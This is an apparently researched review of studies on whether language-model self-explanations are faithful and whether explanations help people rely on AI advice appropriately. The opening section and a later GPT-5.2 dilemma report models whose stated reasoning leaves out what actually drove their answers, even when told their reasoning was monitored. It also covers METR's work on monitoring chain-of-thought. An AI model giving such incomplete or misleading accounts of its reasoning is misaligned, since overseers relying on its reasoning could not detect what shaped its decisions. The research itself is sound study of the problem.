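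For every model, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the preference came from a tool than from a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between tools and user messages ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A second judge's rates were higher for all 15 models but showed the same main patterns.

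*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hint tests will stop being informative as models improve, because better models will ignore misleading hints. The medical results fit this prediction. But the average hint in Young's study changed between 20% and 45% of a model's answers, and about half of the answers in Gema and colleagues' study followed the user's preference. Hints about what a user wants may stay effective longer than hints towards a wrong answer, since models are often meant to adapt to the user.

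Researchers can test some self-explanations by changing the input and running the model again. If the lender's model writes that an income of $65,000 would have been enough for approval, they can set the income to $65,000 and see whether the model approves the loan. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used such self-consistency checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. These checks don't work for free-form accounts that make no testable claim.

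### Predicting the next answer

An explanation that leaves out a hint might still help someone predict the model's other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues were the first to test this for free-text explanations, using counterfactual simulation. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

The explanations could mislead people even when they were factually correct. GPT-4 said that a BLT sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a mainly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find.

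On yes-or-no questions, people who used the explanations to infer the model's other answers were right about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% of the time for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was not clearly better than reasons written afterwards. How plausible people found an explanation barely correlated (about 0.02) with how well it let them predict other answers. But nobody made predictions without the explanations, so the study had no baseline for measuring how much the explanations helped.

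Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added this comparison. They chose 50 short yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, in the style of "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and altered each in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the versions freely, and the other four each followed a rule, such as changing "all" to "some".

The 28 participants saw a question, the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4) and an altered question. They predicted the robot's answer to the altered question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons. In a second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation of its original answer, which was either chain-of-thought reasoning or a post-hoc rationale.

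| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a related question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a related question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a related question | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption changed, such as France having a president and not a king | 36% | 40% |
| Extra facts appeared, such as a possible pet being a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
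| A similar term replaced a key term, such as "sports car" for "car" | 76% | 80% |
| A quantity changed, such as "all birds" to "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61% | 63% |

Hong and Roth give weak evidence for their conclusion that explanations help people anticipate the model. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. This could be chance, and people may also have improved with practice by the second phase. The explanations had a much clearer effect on confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

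The participants' written reasons suggest why the gains were so small. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the altered question. For example, one participant read that a US programme gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and concluded that few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations didn't mention the condition that had changed. Some led people to abandon correct predictions. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant expected the robot to answer that police officers' work was dangerous, but it didn't.

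### Putting a language model in the reader's place

Hong and Roth also had two other language models act as judges, making the predictions with explanations from three models. Seeing the explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, compared with 2 for humans.

The stronger judge gained less partly because it already predicted fairly well without explanations. Some of the gains may also come from the judges guessing more often, because they first had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, while people always had to guess. On the questions people had answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but people didn't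 agree very closely either.

Poché and colleagues showed that model judges can also score well by solving the task themselves, and that hiding the names of the classes rewards explanations that reveal those names. In one of their tests, a judge had to predict whether a classifier would label a short biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One method's explanation linked dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another's showed only that academic words such as "professor" counted against that label. The judge averaged 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling the judge to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores. Poché and colleagues recommend using several judges, testing more cases in which the classifier is wrong, and checking whether an explanation that only reveals the label would work just as well.

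Comparing predictions with and without explanations deals with part of the problem, because a judge that merely solves the task will do equally well both times. Mayne and colleagues used this comparison to test 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one of their seven tasks, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two facts. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each model's explanations achieved:

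Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise from 70% to 80% is a normalised gain of 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The models' self-explanations produced normalised gains of 11% to 37%, which correspond to rises of 4 to 11 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drops for the other families were smaller. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But for the GPT-5 models, another model's explanation of the same answer gave nearly 90% of the benefit.

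Hong and Roth's later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small open-weight models answered questions about passages of text. The attributions came from altering parts of each passage and measuring the effect on the answer. A typical one read "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentences. A judge, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the average gain in exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions.

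| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | +21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.6 |
| Post-hoc rationale | +3.5 |
| Attribution that another model had rewritten more fluently | +2.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 |

Chain-of-thought reasoning did much better here than post-hoc rationales, unlike in the two earlier studies of yes-or-no questions. One reason may be that it sometimes revealed how the model would answer the second question. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question was when that office had opened. The judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. No people took part, so it isn't clear whether they would benefit as much.

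### Incomplete but informative

The hint tests and the prediction tests seem to disagree about whether self-explanations are any good because they change different things. In a hint test, researchers add a hint, which the explanation often leaves out. In most prediction tests, they change the facts of the case or the question, which the explanation usually covers. Leaving out a cause doesn't make the reader's predictions worse as long as that cause stays the same in all the cases they want to predict.

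Suppose the lender's language model follows the old formula but adds 3 points if a branch manager has recommended the applicant. One applicant has an income of $50,000, two missed payments, three years in her job and a recommendation. She scores 10 − 6 + 3 + 3 = 10 and gets the loan. The table shows four accounts of this decision.

| Account | Does it give the real causes? | Does it help with other cases? |
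|---|---|---|
| "Her record was worth 7 points, and the recommendation added the 3 she needed." | Yes | Yes. The reader can tell that she would have been 3 points short without the recommendation. |
| "Her income and time in the job made up for two missed payments." | It leaves out the recommendation. | Yes, for some. The reader will rightly expect a loan for a recommended applicant who earns $70,000 and is otherwise the same. |
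| A printout of every calculation in the network | Yes | No. Nobody could use it to predict anything. |
| "She asked to borrow only a small amount." | No | No. The reader will wrongly expect a refusal if she asks for more. |

The second account fails if she has no recommendation. She would then score 7 and the model would refuse her, but the reader would still expect a loan.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a case of text that helps predict answers without describing their causes. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. Its reasoning can't have described what happened inside the other models, but it contained information about the passage and the question that was relevant to all three.

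Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its account failed in both ways, because the pedestrians' gender had evidently affected the choice and anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong one. Among the models for which the researchers give figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

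How complete an account needs to be depends on its use. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) whether a model's reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, even if it is incomplete, and concluded that it might. METR suggests thinking of the reasoning more as a scratchpad that the model uses for difficult tasks than as a story about how it reached its answer. Monitoring the reasoning is more promising for tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps than for a loan decision that it could make without them.

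Developers may also be able to train models to write more complete accounts. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let a second model predict their answers to altered questions. When the alteration removed a hint, training raised the second model's score for detecting the hint's influence by about 35 points. Training on more general changes to the question raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Training with hints in favour of an answer did not improve the reasoning about hints against one.

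## Do explanations help people decide when to follow a system?

Someone who can predict a system's answers still has to decide whether to follow them. When a loan officer sees that a system recommends refusing an applicant, she can accept the recommendation or overrule it. Accepting a wrong recommendation is called overreliance, and overruling a right one is called underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as avoiding both, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong. In many experiments, explanations have made people follow the advice more often whether it was right or wrong, although supporters of explanations have long hoped they would help people tell the difference.

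### How accuracy and overreliance can rise together

Suppose the officer has to judge whether each of 100 applicants would repay a loan, and the system's advice is right for 80 of them. Explanations raise the share of right advice she accepts from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong advice she accepts from 50% to 65%. There are only two possible answers, so she gets the right one whenever she rejects wrong advice.

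| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts (out of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice she rejects (out of 20) | 10 | 7 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 74 | 79 |
| Underreliance | 20% | 10% |
| Overreliance | 50% | 65% |

With explanations, the officer gets five more cases right but catches three fewer of the system's mistakes. She also becomes slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between how often she accepts each shrinks from 30 percentage points to 25. If she had accepted all the advice, she would have got 80 cases right.

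Whether a change like this improves accuracy depends on how often the system is right:

Change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

Here p is the share of the advice that is right. In the example, the change is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 points. If the system were right 60% of the time, the same behaviour would leave accuracy unchanged (6 − 6 = 0), and at 50%, accuracy would fall by 2.5 points. Researchers could therefore make the same explanations look helpful or harmful just by choosing a more or less accurate system. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A bank that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one might prefer the officer's 74 correct decisions to her 79.

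These acceptance rates don't show whether the advice changed the officer's mind. If she had already decided to refuse an applicant and then saw the system recommend a refusal, she agreed with the system without relying on it. To separate agreement from influence, researchers can ask people to decide before they see the advice, although deciding first may itself make people rely on it less. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures for such experiments, which Max Schemmer and others introduced in 2023:

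Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

If the officer is wrong at first in 20 cases where the system is right, and switches to its answer in 12 of them, her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she is right at first in 10 cases where the system is wrong, and keeps her answer in 4 of them, her relative self-reliance is 40%. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the chatbot with preset questions raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

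Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Ten used simple rates of overreliance and underreliance, ten used the newer pair of measures, and two classified the influence of the advice as beneficial or harmful. These differences make their results hard to compare. Twenty of the 22 studies tested lay people or online workers, so they provide little evidence about how professionals rely on advice in their own field.

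### Most of the benefit comes from the advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in a meta-analysis. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had done the same with nine. Both compared separate groups of people on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, and both expressed the differences in standard deviations:

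Effect size = (average accuracy of one group − average accuracy of the other) / standard deviation of people's accuracy

In a recent experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026), accuracy varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points. With that much variation, an effect size of 0.5 would be a gain of about 6 points, and one of 0.1 a gain of about 1 point.

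| Comparison | Haag | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. In both analyses, people did much better with explained advice than on their own, but only slightly better than with unexplained advice. The analyses share some articles, so they are not independent. Haag's gives the better estimate of the small effect of explanations, because its comparison of explained and unexplained advice covered 7,706 people, while the earlier one covered 999.

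The effects also varied widely around this average. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect of adding explanations in another study could lie anywhere from −0.59 (a substantial harm) to 0.74 (a substantial benefit). The largest benefit in their analysis came from the diabetes experiments by van der Waa and colleagues, which were small and found no significant improvement in people's decisions.

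Haag also rated the studies for risk of bias, meaning flaws that could distort their results. Some researchers, for example, had not reported how they assigned people to groups, and others had excluded participants after assigning them. The average benefit of adding explanations was 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, but without them the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Explanations may still help a little, but the more careful studies give little reason to expect a large benefit.

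Haag found no significant difference between kinds of explanation. The average effects were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

Both meta-analyses measured only accuracy, so they can't show whether explanations changed overreliance. An average effect close to zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that the explanations made them accept more advice, both right and wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

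Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. According to Mishra and colleagues, Vaccaro's team analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. This is compatible with the large benefits in the other meta-analyses. The loan officer may well do better with advice than without it, but even with explanations she gets 79 cases right, one fewer than the system alone.

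### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

In an influential experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge book and beer reviews and answer law school entrance exam questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Experts had written some of the explanations, so the problem was not just that computer-generated explanations are poor.

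Whether an explanation makes people more likely to follow wrong recommendations can depend on the kind of explanation. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) compared feature attributions with predicted outcomes, which are the AI's predictions of what each choice would lead to, such as a profit in dollars. People followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% with feature attributions and 70.9% with predicted outcomes. A predicted profit comes from the same AI as the recommendation, so someone who doubts the recommendation has no more reason to believe the profit, though it may look like independent support.

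An explanation may also help people reject wrong advice in one way and make them more likely to follow it in another. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge prices with an AI's help, and gave some of them feature attributions. After adjustment for other factors, people who found the AI more transparent gave up a right answer for wrong advice less often. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both of these views were associated with giving up right answers more often. The researchers controlled only who saw explanations, so the links between these attitudes and people's decisions may not be causal. If they are, the same explanation could help people examine the advice and also make them feel less need to examine it.

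### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

People may also accept wrong advice because it isn't worth their while to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking, because people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. In a simple version of this account, someone checks the advice when

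chance that the advice is wrong × value of catching the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose the loan officer thinks the system is wrong in 20% of cases, and that catching a mistake is worth $50 to her. Checking is then worth an average of 0.2 × $50 = $10 per case. If reading the whole application would take time worth $15, she will accept the system's advice without checking it. An explanation would make checking worthwhile if it let her check the advice in time worth $4, but not if it took as long to study as the application. She also wouldn't need an explanation for an application so simple that she could assess it herself in time worth $2.

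Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced how often people followed wrong advice when the mazes were hard and the explanations made the AI's answer much easier to check. They did not help when people could easily solve the maze themselves. People also followed wrong advice less often when they could earn more for a correct answer.

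In everyday life, too, being right matters more for some tasks than others. Raees and Papangelis give the example of an email to one's boss, which most people would check before sending, while few would take as much care judging the mood of a tweet. The tasks in many experiments on explanations are closer to judging the tweet, because online workers make dozens of similar judgements for a small fixed payment. This may be one reason so many of these experiments have found little benefit from explanations.

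The cost-benefit account also fits Buçinca and colleagues' finding that people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they could compare photographs of meals than when they saw a list of ingredients. But the account assumes that people know roughly how often the advice is wrong. Someone who thinks the system is almost never wrong will see no point in checking, however easy it is.

### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

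Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. In their view, making an explanation easier to read won't help if people still can't use it to check the answer. When an AI solves a maze by drawing a line through it, people can check the solution by seeing whether the line crosses a wall. But a feature attribution for a loan decision might show that missed payments took 3 points off the applicant's score, which doesn't tell the loan officer whether the applicant will repay.

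Chen, Feng and colleagues had similarly argued that an explanation can reveal mistakes only to people who have relevant knowledge of their own. In the maze, people need to know only that paths can't go through walls. For a loan decision, they would need information about the applicant or about lending that the system lacks.

Explanations can help people make more correct decisions by persuading them to follow a good system, even if they verify nothing. When Mishra and colleagues added written explanations to an AI's advice about used cars, people made more correct decisions but got no better at rejecting wrong advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people became more accurate by agreeing with it more often. Anything else that persuaded them to agree as often would have helped as much, including a false explanation.

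A better test is whether explanations can help people reject wrong advice specifically, when they can't verify it. Kim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that they can. In their experiment, according to Mishra and colleagues, people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanations contradicted themselves. A contradiction warns the reader that something is wrong, even though it doesn't show what the right answer is. People also relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that people clicked on any of the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Most of them can't have been using the sources to verify the answer, and they may have been reacting to how credible the sources looked.

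In another experiment, by Max Schemmer and others in 2023, feature attributions made people more likely to switch to right advice without making them more likely to accept wrong advice. The attributions therefore improved appropriate reliance, even though this kind of explanation seldom lets anyone verify an answer.

Explanations can also affect how far people follow a system in general. When LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, readers learned that it might fail on messages without them. This helps people decide whether to use the classifier, even though it doesn't tell them whether a particular label is correct.

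Fok and Weld's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but a weaker version seems right. To catch a particular mistake, people need something in the explanation that they can check against a source other than the AI's own confidence, such as the rules of a maze, a photograph, their own knowledge or basic logic. Most feature attributions give lay people little to check this way, which would help explain why the average benefit of these attributions is so small.

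### Does persuasive wording make it worse?

A language model can turn any recommendation into a fluent argument, which might make overreliance worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a person's income was above a certain level, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and some also saw explanations it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

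Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more persuasive explanations did not make people follow the AI more often or make their decisions less accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction, but people who saw an extremely persuasive explanation did not. The extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. They also made people take longer to decide.

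The neutral explanations led people to follow a mostly accurate AI more often but did not improve accuracy, and an exploratory analysis suggests why. People who saw only the predictions followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones. Adding explanations made people more likely to follow wrong predictions, by at least as much as it did for right ones. A plain account of the reasons for a wrong answer was enough to make people follow it more often, so asking a model to avoid persuasive language wouldn't solve the problem.

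The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues lets us look more closely at both kinds of mistake. They recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or assessing used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the right answers. Half the participants also read the model's reasons.

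| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

With explanations, people accepted right advice more often, and this increase was statistically significant. They also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but that drop was not significant. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. This gain was significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned, which looks only for an improvement, but only borderline by the usual two-sided standard. The researchers found no sign that explanations affected people's response to right advice differently from their response to wrong advice. The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more willing to agree with the AI in general.

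This was useful because underreliance was the bigger problem. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and the AI was right in more than two-thirds of those cases. Even the most accurate group got 66.9% of the prices right, while someone who accepted all the advice would have got 75%.

That group had seen separate verdicts as well as explanations. The researchers had asked GPT-5.1 to judge each car from its photographs alone and from its specifications alone, and they showed half of the participants these verdicts beside the overall one. The separate verdicts increased acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but they reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. People followed the overall advice more often when they could see that the two verdicts agreed, and they made no use of disagreements. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right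 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not. Participants had no way of knowing this, and in everyday life it is sensible to trust a conclusion more when two sources support it.

### Reasons or evidence?

An explanation can give reasons for an answer or point to evidence that people can read themselves. Warren and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave a certainty level. Participants could open the two documents it had used on the same page. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the certainty level, and a third read neither explanation. Participants then chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

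| Explanation | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. All three groups were much better at telling right advice from wrong than the participants in the used-car experiment, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Choosing to do more research is also more cautious than declaring the verdict wrong.

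Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, including the AI's explanations (52%). Nearly everyone opened at least one document, a far larger share than in experiments where people had to follow a link to another website. This fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort.

People who received written reasons looked at less of the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% of those who read reasons for the certainty and 57% of those who read reasons for the verdict. In this experiment, people partly used the explanations in place of reading the evidence, but their decisions were not clearly worse. Some participants used the explanations to check the AI's logic, and noticed when its reasons did not match the documents.

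Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's output whichever explanation they saw. Their results are consistent with this but can't establish it, because every participant had access to the documents and there was no comparison group without them. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability, such as whether a document contained statistics. These participants might therefore also have believed a false document that contained many statistics.

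### Screening proposals and diagnosing skin disease

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested written explanations on people doing a real screening job. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 proposals from a competition for solutions to social problems. The evaluators worked alone, with an AI's recommendations, or with the same recommendations and written reasons for them. Across 3,002 decisions, those who had the AI's help were 19% more likely than those who worked alone to make the choice it recommended.

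The written reasons had the most influence when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the research, in which evaluators who read the reasons rejected more proposals that a panel of experts would have let through. Recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not, even though evaluators followed them more often. The researchers think evaluators relied on the text instead of doing their own checking.

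These results are somewhat uncertain. The 2025 paper had concluded that evaluators did better with either kind of help than without it. Quality was also judged by a panel of experts, who can misjudge an unusual idea. But rejecting good proposals is especially worrying, because nobody is likely to look at a rejected proposal again and discover the error.

If people need their own knowledge to make good use of an explanation, experts should be harder to mislead than lay people. A study in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 asked 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin disease from photographs. They had either an AI's answer alone or the answer with additional help, such as an explanation by a language model or pictures of similar cases. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the main results.

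Written explanations affected lay people's accuracy more than the AI's answer alone or the similar pictures did, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They improved accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with written explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone. The explanations also often made lay people more confident in a wrong diagnosis. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague explanation contains fewer claims that a reader could recognize as false.

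The physicians were not misled in this way when the AI was wrong, apparently because their medical knowledge protected them from bad explanations. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better when they had written explanations, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague or order another test. But the explanations did not make their diagnoses more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. Physicians improved by 17.7% with the explanations and by 25.8% with only the answer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

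## Is there a better aid than explaining a recommendation?

Explanations have done little to improve how people use AI advice, so researchers have looked for other ways to help. Warren and colleagues sort the remedies for overreliance into those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help people understand the system and its reliability. Tim Miller, whose earlier survey urged researchers to learn from how people explain things, now thinks that for some decisions a system shouldn't recommend a single answer.

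### Evidence for and against

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. In a poll of over 100 people at a talk, only three preferred Bluster. Most AI systems that explain their recommendations are like Bluster, and Miller argues that this works against how people decide:

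1. People facing a difficult decision usually think of a few likely options and then look for evidence about each.
2. Good decision makers look for evidence against the option they favour as well as evidence for it.
3. A recommendation draws attention to one option, which can make people fixate on it.
4. The explanation usually supports that option and counts against the others, so it doesn't help people test the recommendation or develop an alternative.
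5. A system should therefore let people choose which options to examine, and show them evidence for and against each.

Miller calls this approach evaluative AI. It is meant for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to think about. Even contrastive explanations, which Miller's earlier work favoured, count as Bluster here because they explain why the system's answer is better than another.

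In support of the second step, Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people counterevidence, but a weaker reason to withhold recommendations, since a recommendation could also be the conclusion they test.

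Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind using a measure called weight of evidence:

Weight of evidence = ln [P(fact | outcome) / P(fact | any other outcome)]

A positive weight supports the outcome and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a loan officer is considering the applicant whom the lender's formula refused. Equal numbers of the lender's past borrowers repaid on time, repaid late and defaulted. Two missed payments appeared in the records of 10% of those who repaid on time and 40% of each of the other groups, so the weight of two missed payments for repaying on time is ln(0.10 / 0.40) = −1.39. Incomes of about $50,000 were found among 15% of those who defaulted and 30% of each of the other groups, and three years in the job was equally common in all three.

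| Fact about the applicant | Repays on time | Repays late | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments | −1.39 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| Income of $50,000 | +0.29 | +0.29 | −0.69 |
| Three years in the job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1.10 | +0.76 | −0.22 |

An ordinary system might recommend refusing the loan and cite the missed payments. The table also shows that the applicant's income counts against a default, which matters if the lender still makes money on late repayments. If the officer knows that the bank recorded both missed payments by mistake, they can ignore that row, and the remaining evidence no longer counts against repaying on time.

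With only two possible outcomes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so the display would be much like an ordinary feature attribution with the recommendation hidden.

### Does showing the evidence work?

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge how likely each of 12 houses was to have a low, medium or high price. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
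|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error in the stated likelihoods (Brier score) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the likelihood people gave and what was true, so lower is better. People who saw evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than both other groups and took no longer.

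This benefit probably depends on the model being wrong so often. Compared with showing people a recommendation, showing them the evidence for all three prices reduced their agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and with right ones by about 7. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, they would lose more correct answers than they could gain.

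The evidence could also mislead people. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price, and all the participants chose medium, but the true price was high.

A second test was less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income. One group could click buttons to see evidence for and against, based on SHAP values. Their average Brier score was 0.23, the worst of the five groups, compared with 0.20 for people with no help and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant. The evidence group took about 52 seconds per case, compared with about 41 for those two groups.

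Only 57 of the 91 people in the evidence group opened all the evidence. When describing how they had decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the people they were judging, compared with 3.1 for participants who had worked alone. Kornowicz suggests that the evidence group may have handed some of their thinking to the AI, which Miller's proposal was supposed to prevent.

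The two experiments differed in many ways, so it's hard to say why their results disagree. One possible reason is that Kornowicz's participants had only two outcomes to consider, which leaves little room for exploring alternatives. They also had 20 facts about each person, while Le and colleagues' participants had six about each house.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy alone might not reveal. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present, with simulated AI help that was 70% accurate. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before saying yes (the criterion):

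Sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Criterion = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into standard deviations from 50%. Suppose one loan officer correctly flags 84% of bad loans and wrongly flags 16% of good ones. These rates give Z values of about 1 and −1, so the officer's sensitivity is 2 and the criterion is 0. A second officer flags 93% of bad loans and 31% of good ones, which gives Z values of about 1.5 and −0.5, a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of −0.5. The second officer distinguishes bad loans from good ones equally well but needs less evidence to flag a loan, and so turns away more good customers.

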